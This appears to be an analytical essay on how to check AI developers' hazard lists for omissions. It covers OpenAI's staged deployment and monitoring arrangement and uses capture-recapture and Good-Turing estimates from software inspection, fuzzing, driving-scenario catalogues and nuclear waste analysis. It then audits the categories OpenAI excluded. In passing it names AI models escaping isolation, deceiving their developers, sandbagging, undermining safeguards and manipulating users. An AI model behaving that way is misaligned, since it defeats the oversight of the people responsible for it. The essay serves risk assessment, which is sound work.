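OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a new arrangement that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a required safety review between stages. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it uses its own strongest models to test whether the barriers hold. As access widens, it depends more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the system around it.

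These changes address the timing problem. They also resemble the NRC's answer to unrecognised hazards, because several layers of protection can stop an accident that no list describes. OpenAI likewise concludes from the break-in that it should not rely on isolation alone. But most of these layers protect against a model that attacks or escapes. They would do little about a model that stays within every technical limit but makes its users dependent on it or gradually changes their political opinions.

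OpenAI has also invited four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and systems, partly to uncover failures that it "may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. The four concentrate on alignment, monitoring and safeguards, so they are more likely to find an overlooked way for a model to deceive its developer than an overlooked social harm.

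By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It applied the April 2025 thresholds when it designated Astra as Critical in September, and the November publication described new procedures but announced no new entry criteria. As far as the public record shows, the five criteria and the three Tracked Categories have not changed. OpenAI has strengthened its protection against loss of control without promoting the related Research Categories, and it has put manipulation only on the list it wrote for regulators.

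OpenAI has since proposed a limit that would depend less on categories. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A limit on general ability could restrain a model whose dangers nobody had listed, but it would work only if perplexity is a reliable indicator of danger. OSHA made a similar assumption about the instability rating when it chose which reactive chemicals to regulate.

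## How to test a hazard list for omissions

An auditor can sometimes estimate how many hazards a list is missing. Software engineers judge how much a search has missed using two methods borrowed from biologists, who have a similar problem with animals they haven't caught. Capture–recapture compares what two or more searchers found, and the Good–Turing estimate uses the number of things found only once.

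### Estimating the total from two lists

Suppose two teams independently list the hazards of the same system. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 hazards appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it finds half of all hazards, its 30 must be half of the total, so the estimate is

(40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unseen. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that biologists do the same calculation with animals. They tag and release one catch, then count the tagged animals in a second catch. A low count suggests a large population.

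The formula gives a total of about 47 hazards for the final lists of the two British defence contractors, one more than the companies had found between them. Halfway through the project, the same calculation would have put the number of missing hazards at about 12.

These figures depend on assumptions that seldom hold for hazard teams. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, explain that the basic formula treats every item as equally easy to find. Suppose two teams examine a system with 40 obvious hazards, each of which a team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. Each team would list about 38 hazards, and about 33 would appear on both lists. The formula would estimate a total of about 44. Together the teams would have found about 43, so they would expect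 to be missing one hazard when they were missing about 17, nearly all obscure.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on software and the other on staff, their lists will have few hazards in common even if together they include nearly all of them.

### Tests on software inspections

At first, software engineers planted artificial faults in a program and counted how many the testers found. If testers find 80 per cent of the planted faults, they have presumably found about 80 per cent of the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. Engineers later compared the faults that several inspectors found independently.

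To see how well this works, Briand and colleagues used inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at a NASA centre. The faults in these documents were already known, or at least those that the authors and later developers had found. The researchers grouped the inspectors into every possible team of two, three and so on, and compared each team's estimate with the known number of faults.

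Most estimates were too low. No method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the error was still more than 27 per cent in a typical case with three, even for one of the better methods. With four or more inspectors, the best methods had a typical error of 5 to 16 per cent. These methods allow some faults to be harder to find than others. The simplest version of the one that Briand and colleagues recommend, the jackknife, adds to the list most of the number of faults that only one inspector found. If four inspectors find 30 faults and 12 of these have a single finder, the estimate is

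30 + (12 × 3 ÷ 4) = 39.

Comparing two hazard teams probably provides too little data for a precise estimate of how many hazards were missed. The comparison is more useful as a warning, because a small overlap between the lists of two teams that covered the same scope shows that each team missed many hazards.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that unmet assumptions lead to underestimates, and proposed correcting them with a factor based on experience. AI developers don't yet have the record of completed hazard searches needed to calculate such a factor. Even in software, most research has evaluated capture-recapture methods rather than used them. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) concluded that the field needed more experience of applying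 them.

One application is crowdtesting, in which a company asks many outside testers to try its software. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch. The method predicted 24 bugs in total. A manager could not have known from the list of 12 alone that the testing might be half finished.

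### The chance that the next incident is new

The Good–Turing estimate needs only one set of observations. Suppose an auditor sorts 300 incidents into classes and finds 12 that are the only ones of their class. The chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is then about

12 ÷ 300 = 4%.

We can see why by removing one incident at a time and asking whether an auditor who had seen only the other 299 would have been prepared for it. For 12 of the 300, the auditor would not have been. The next incident is in much the same position as a removed one, because the auditor has not seen it and has only the other incidents to go on.

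The result is a probability, not a number of missing classes. A 4 per cent chance could come from one unseen class that causes 4 per cent of incidents or from 400 classes that each cause 0.01 per cent. The result also doesn't measure severity. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new classes a further batch of incidents will contain. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), it works well if the new batch is no larger than the old one but can become unstable for larger batches.

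Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought these ideas to software testing by treating each distinct path through a program's code as a species. A fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, collects the specimens. Böhme ran one for a week on a widely used program for reading images.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen only once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
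|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | About 1 in 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | About 1 in 1.3 million |

The fuzzer had found no crashes at either point. Because a crash would count as a new species, an engineer could still use the estimate to put a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

Estimating the total number of paths was harder. Böhme squared the number of paths seen once and divided by twice the number seen twice to estimate how many were undiscovered. After 12 hours this gave about 1,430, so the fuzzer seemed to have found 78 per cent of all paths. After a week, the estimated total was lower, and the 12-hour search had apparently found 91 per cent. The early estimate overstated how much was missing, which is the safer error, but an estimate can also understate it. Ten minutes into a run, Böhme's method predicted that the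 fuzzer would have covered 71.7 per cent of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it had covered 83.3 per cent. Fuzzers build on their own discoveries, so one lucky input can lead to a whole region of the program. Similarly, one surprising incident can make people think of ten more hazards.

Researchers still have few ways to check such estimates, because nobody knows the true number of reachable paths in a large program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose generating artificial programs for which that number is known. For real programs, they would group the same results into shorter or longer periods, such as 15 or 60 minutes, and check whether the estimate stays the same, as it should if the method is reliable. An auditor could do the same with incidents, grouping them by week and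 by month.

### Applying the estimate to AI incidents

So far, Good–Turing estimates for AI have covered operating conditions more than hazards. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to deployed machine-learning systems. It counts conditions that a system has encountered too few times to handle reliably, as well as those it has never encountered. No one seems to have published an estimate of either kind for an AI developer's hazard list.

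Incident records could supply the data, but only if they show how often each kind of failure occurs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, make this point about software bugs. Their method needs data on users' real encounters with bugs, not a list with one entry per bug. Each bug appears only once on such a list, so the formula would give a 100 per cent chance that the next bug is new. A hazard list with the duplicates removed has the same problem.

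The estimate is described as a cautious upper bound, but it is cautious only on average. In one simulation, a program had 20 equally common bugs and users reported 25 encounters. The average estimate was 29.3 per cent, slightly above the true average of 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was too low in 47 per cent of individual samples. A developer has only one sample, so should add a margin to the estimate.

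The choice of classes can completely change the estimated chance of finding a new one. If an auditor sorts 300 AI incidents into seven broad domains, each domain will probably contain several incidents, and the estimate will be zero. If the auditor describes each incident in detail, all 300 may be unique, and the estimate will be 100 per cent. The auditor therefore has to define the classes before counting, preferably by grouping incidents that need the same safeguard.

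A sample of incidents can miss rare hazards even when the hazard classes are well chosen. A hazard that causes one incident in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing among 300 incidents. A larger sample reduces that chance, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen probability is reliable for every possible pattern of rare and common classes.

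### Scenario catalogues for automated driving

Engineers who test automated cars also need to know whether a list is complete. They sort traffic into scenario types, such as lane changes or emergency braking, and test the car in each. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask how much driving data is enough to conclude that no type is missing.

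Engineers add an imaginary undiscovered type of traffic situation to the catalogue and calculate how many samples they would need for a 95 per cent chance of seeing every type at least once. If the imaginary type makes up one in 1,000 situations, they need about 3,000 samples. If it makes up one in 100,000, they need more than 330,000. If they collect that many without finding a new type, they can conclude that any missing type is probably rarer than the imaginary one, but not that the catalogue is complete.

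The data also has to come from the places where the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues mention that kangaroos can challenge a driving system, and no amount of data from German motorways would reveal that problem.

Most of Hauer and colleagues' tests used invented traffic patterns. The one based on real data had only six types, because earlier researchers had written the types by hand and assigned every recording to one of them. Hauer and colleagues point out that this prevents anyone from discovering a seventh. Other projects derive the categories from the data. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) groups similar recordings by computer. A thesis by Celin for the StreetWise project, which collects everyday traffic scenarios, combines experts' knowledge with estimators from biology.

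AI auditors have the same problem when they sort incidents into an existing risk taxonomy. They need a category for incidents that don't fit, and someone has to read what ends up in it.

### Why a shared screening rule defeats the comparison

Suppose a system has 100 hazards and a screening rule bars 40 of them. Two teams apply the rule, and each independently finds 80 per cent of the other 60. Each team lists 48 hazards, and about 38.4 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

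(48 × 48) ÷ 38.4 = 60.

The teams have found about 58 hazards between them, so they would report that only two or three are missing, when the real number is 42. Their calculation correctly estimates that they could have listed 60 hazards, but it can't detect the 40 that neither team was allowed to list.

Adding teams that follow the same rule would make this problem worse. Ten such teams would find nearly all of the 60 hazards the rule admits and would agree closely, so a manager would be more confident in a list that still lacked the other 40. The Frontier Model Forum's members would have the same problem if they compared their lists, because they use similar entry criteria.

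The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness when a rule controls which incidents people report. If a database accepts only incidents with an identifiable victim, a slow loss of public trust will never appear in it, even as a class with one entry. Böhme acknowledges a similar limit in a footnote, where he says his statistical claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the fuzzer can't produce a certain kind of file, no estimate from its results covers the faults that such a file would trigger.

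To find what a rule has removed, an auditor has to examine the rule and the hazards it was applied to.

### How nuclear waste analysts record exclusions

Analysts of underground nuclear waste repositories check for omissions by listing the features, events and processes that could affect a site over thousands of years. Examples include a fault in the rock (a feature), an earthquake (an event) and the corrosion of waste containers (a process). Because processes are a separate category, the list can include slow damage that doesn't begin with a dramatic event.

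The analysts then decide whether to include each entry in their calculations. In the United States, they can exclude an entry because it is too improbable, because leaving it out would not significantly change the results, or because a regulation requires it. They have to give the technical basis for each decision, so a reviewer can dispute the decision on any of the several hundred entries.

The US government planned a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada but never opened it. The NRC's rules for the site exclude any event with less than one chance in 100 million of occurring in a year, or about one in 10,000 over 10,000 years. Experts put the chance of magma reaching the repository slightly above that cut-off, so the analysts had to calculate what an eruption would do. If they had not recorded the probabilities, a reader might have dismissed an eruption as too far-fetched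 or wondered why the analysis included it.

Even this procedure needed a correction for slow harm. The safety standard for Yucca Mountain eventually covered a million years, but analysts could still exclude many entries that had little effect in the first 10,000. Regulators therefore required analysts to consider several subjects over the longer period, including climate change and general corrosion of the containers. The probability cut-off also looks less strict over that period, since an event at the cut-off of one chance in 100 million a year has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in a million years.

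A written reason for excluding a hazard can be wrong, and analysts can still split a large risk into parts that each fall below the cut-off, but recording the reasons makes both problems easier to find. The record also separates exclusions based on evidence from those based on a regulation, which would change only if the regulation did.

### An audit for AI hazard lists

An auditor of an AI developer's list could adapt this procedure in five steps:

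1. Log every candidate hazard and every rule that removed it.
2. Repeat the screening with one rule relaxed.
3. Put an upper limit on the combined risk of the removed hazards.
4. Have a second team make a list under different rules.
5. Test the list on later incidents.

The log should include rejected ideas as well as accepted ones. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register record the scope and assumptions behind the search, the methods used and each change over time. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes a public record of every document its team has included or excluded. Developers could do the same for hazards. The log should list every rule that a hazard fails, not just the first, because the next step requires the full list.

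In that step, the auditor drops one rule, applies the others, and sees which hazards return. Suppose a developer has removed 30 candidates. Twelve fail only a "measurable" rule, three fail only a severity rule, and 15 fail both "measurable" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Relaxing "measurable" brings back 12 hazards, but relaxing "instantaneous or irremediable" brings back none, so that rule looks harmless even though it helps exclude half of the candidates. The auditor should therefore also relax the rules in pairs. Five criteria make ten pairs, which is manageable. The auditor should test unwritten rules in the same way, because a developer that lists only capabilities would still miss other kinds of risk even if it relaxed every written criterion.

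In the third step, the auditor asks for an upper limit on each removed hazard's yearly chance of causing severe harm, then adds the limits, as reactor analysts do. If 40 removed hazards each have a limit of one in 1,000, their combined chance is at most 4 per cent a year. A developer that accepts a total of 1 per cent could not justify removing them all, even though each looks negligible. The sum is still a valid upper limit if the hazards are related, but it doesn't include harm that arises only when two of them combine. Many AI hazards will have no defensible limit, and the auditor should mark those as unknown rather than zero.

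The second team should include people with different training and should write its own list before it sees the developer's. Its rules matter as much as its members. In the example with 100 hazards, suppose the second team's rule also bars 40, but has no connection with the first team's rule, so that only 16 hazards are barred by both. Each team still finds 48, but now only about 23 appear on both lists. The estimate is

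(48 × 48) ÷ 23.04 = 100,

which is correct. The teams would have found 73 hazards and would know that about 27 were missing. If the two rules had 32 barred hazards in common, the estimate would be only 69. A second team whose rules are slightly reworded versions of the first team's would therefore add little.

Finally, the auditor fixes the date and wording of the list and compares it with incidents that happen afterwards. For each incident, the auditor records whether the hazard was listed, screened out, covered only by a broader category or missing altogether. The auditor should decide in advance what counts as a match, since almost any incident can seem to fit "cybersecurity" or "misuse" after the fact. The test also needs enough incidents. If the hazards missing from the list cause 1 per cent of all incidents, the auditor would need about 300 incidents to have a 95 per cent chance of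 seeing at least one caused by a missing hazard.

Incident databases over-represent events that attract attention, so this step will probably reveal missing kinds of fraud sooner than missing kinds of dependence. Surveys that follow the same users for several years could reveal some of the kinds of dependence it misses.

### Relaxing OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI has published enough about its 2025 exclusions for an outsider to attempt the second step. It gives reasons for moving or removing several capabilities but does not state which of its five criteria any of them failed. The table shows which criterion each reason suggests.

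| Excluded capability | Criterion suggested by OpenAI's reason (failed criterion not stated) | Likely effect of relaxing that criterion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation | "Measurable", but perhaps "plausible" or "severe" | Both return if measurement is the only obstacle |
| Nuclear | "Measurable", but perhaps also "plausible" or "net new" | Returns unless the physical barriers are a separate reason |
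| Radiological | None; OpenAI gives no separate reason | Unclear |
| Sandbagging; undermining safeguards | Possibly none of the five | Possibly no effect |
| Persuasion | "Severe" | Returns if it meets the other four |

For the two kinds of autonomy, an immature threat model could mean that nobody can describe a convincing path to severe harm, or that nobody can test for one. OpenAI's general description of Research Categories suggests the problem is testing, because it mentions capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Severity is probably not the obstacle for autonomous replication, since OpenAI's definition of that category already refers to severe harm. OpenAI lists converting autonomous replication to a Tracked Category as its response.

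Relaxing the "measurable" criterion would be enough to put nuclear weapons on the list if secrecy is the only problem, but not if physical barriers mean that a model's help would make too little difference. These reasons apply poorly to radiological weapons, because a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives doesn't need fissile material or a working nuclear bomb design. OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct", yet gives no separate reason for excluding them.

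Sandbagging and undermining safeguards may have failed a rule that is not among OpenAI's five published criteria. OpenAI says some Research Categories don't cause direct risks but could weaken protections against other dangers. It doesn't say which ones, though these two fit the description best. If directness is a requirement, OpenAI should add it to the published criteria so that others can question it.

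Persuasion seems to have failed the severity criterion, but OpenAI's phrase "do not fit the criteria" leaves open whether it failed others too. OpenAI also argued that persuasion needs solutions at the level of society, but that isn't one of the five criteria.

On this reading, the "measurable" criterion probably excludes the most hazards. Relaxing it could restore both kinds of autonomy and perhaps nuclear weapons to the list. No published reason for an exclusion clearly relies on "instantaneous or irremediable", the criterion that worries critics who write about accumulative harm. That criterion may still have excluded hazards, because OpenAI explains only its decisions about capabilities that appeared in one of its frameworks. The public record doesn't show, for example, whether anyone at OpenAI proposed gradual disempowerment and had it rejected.

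OpenAI could supply much of the missing information quite easily. It covered all five criteria in a few sentences when it explained why it tracks AI self-improvement. It described the risk as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, mentioned severe consequences, and referred to the tests it uses. Doing the same for the five Research Categories and persuasion would take 30 short judgements, or 35 if OpenAI assessed nuclear and radiological weapons separately.
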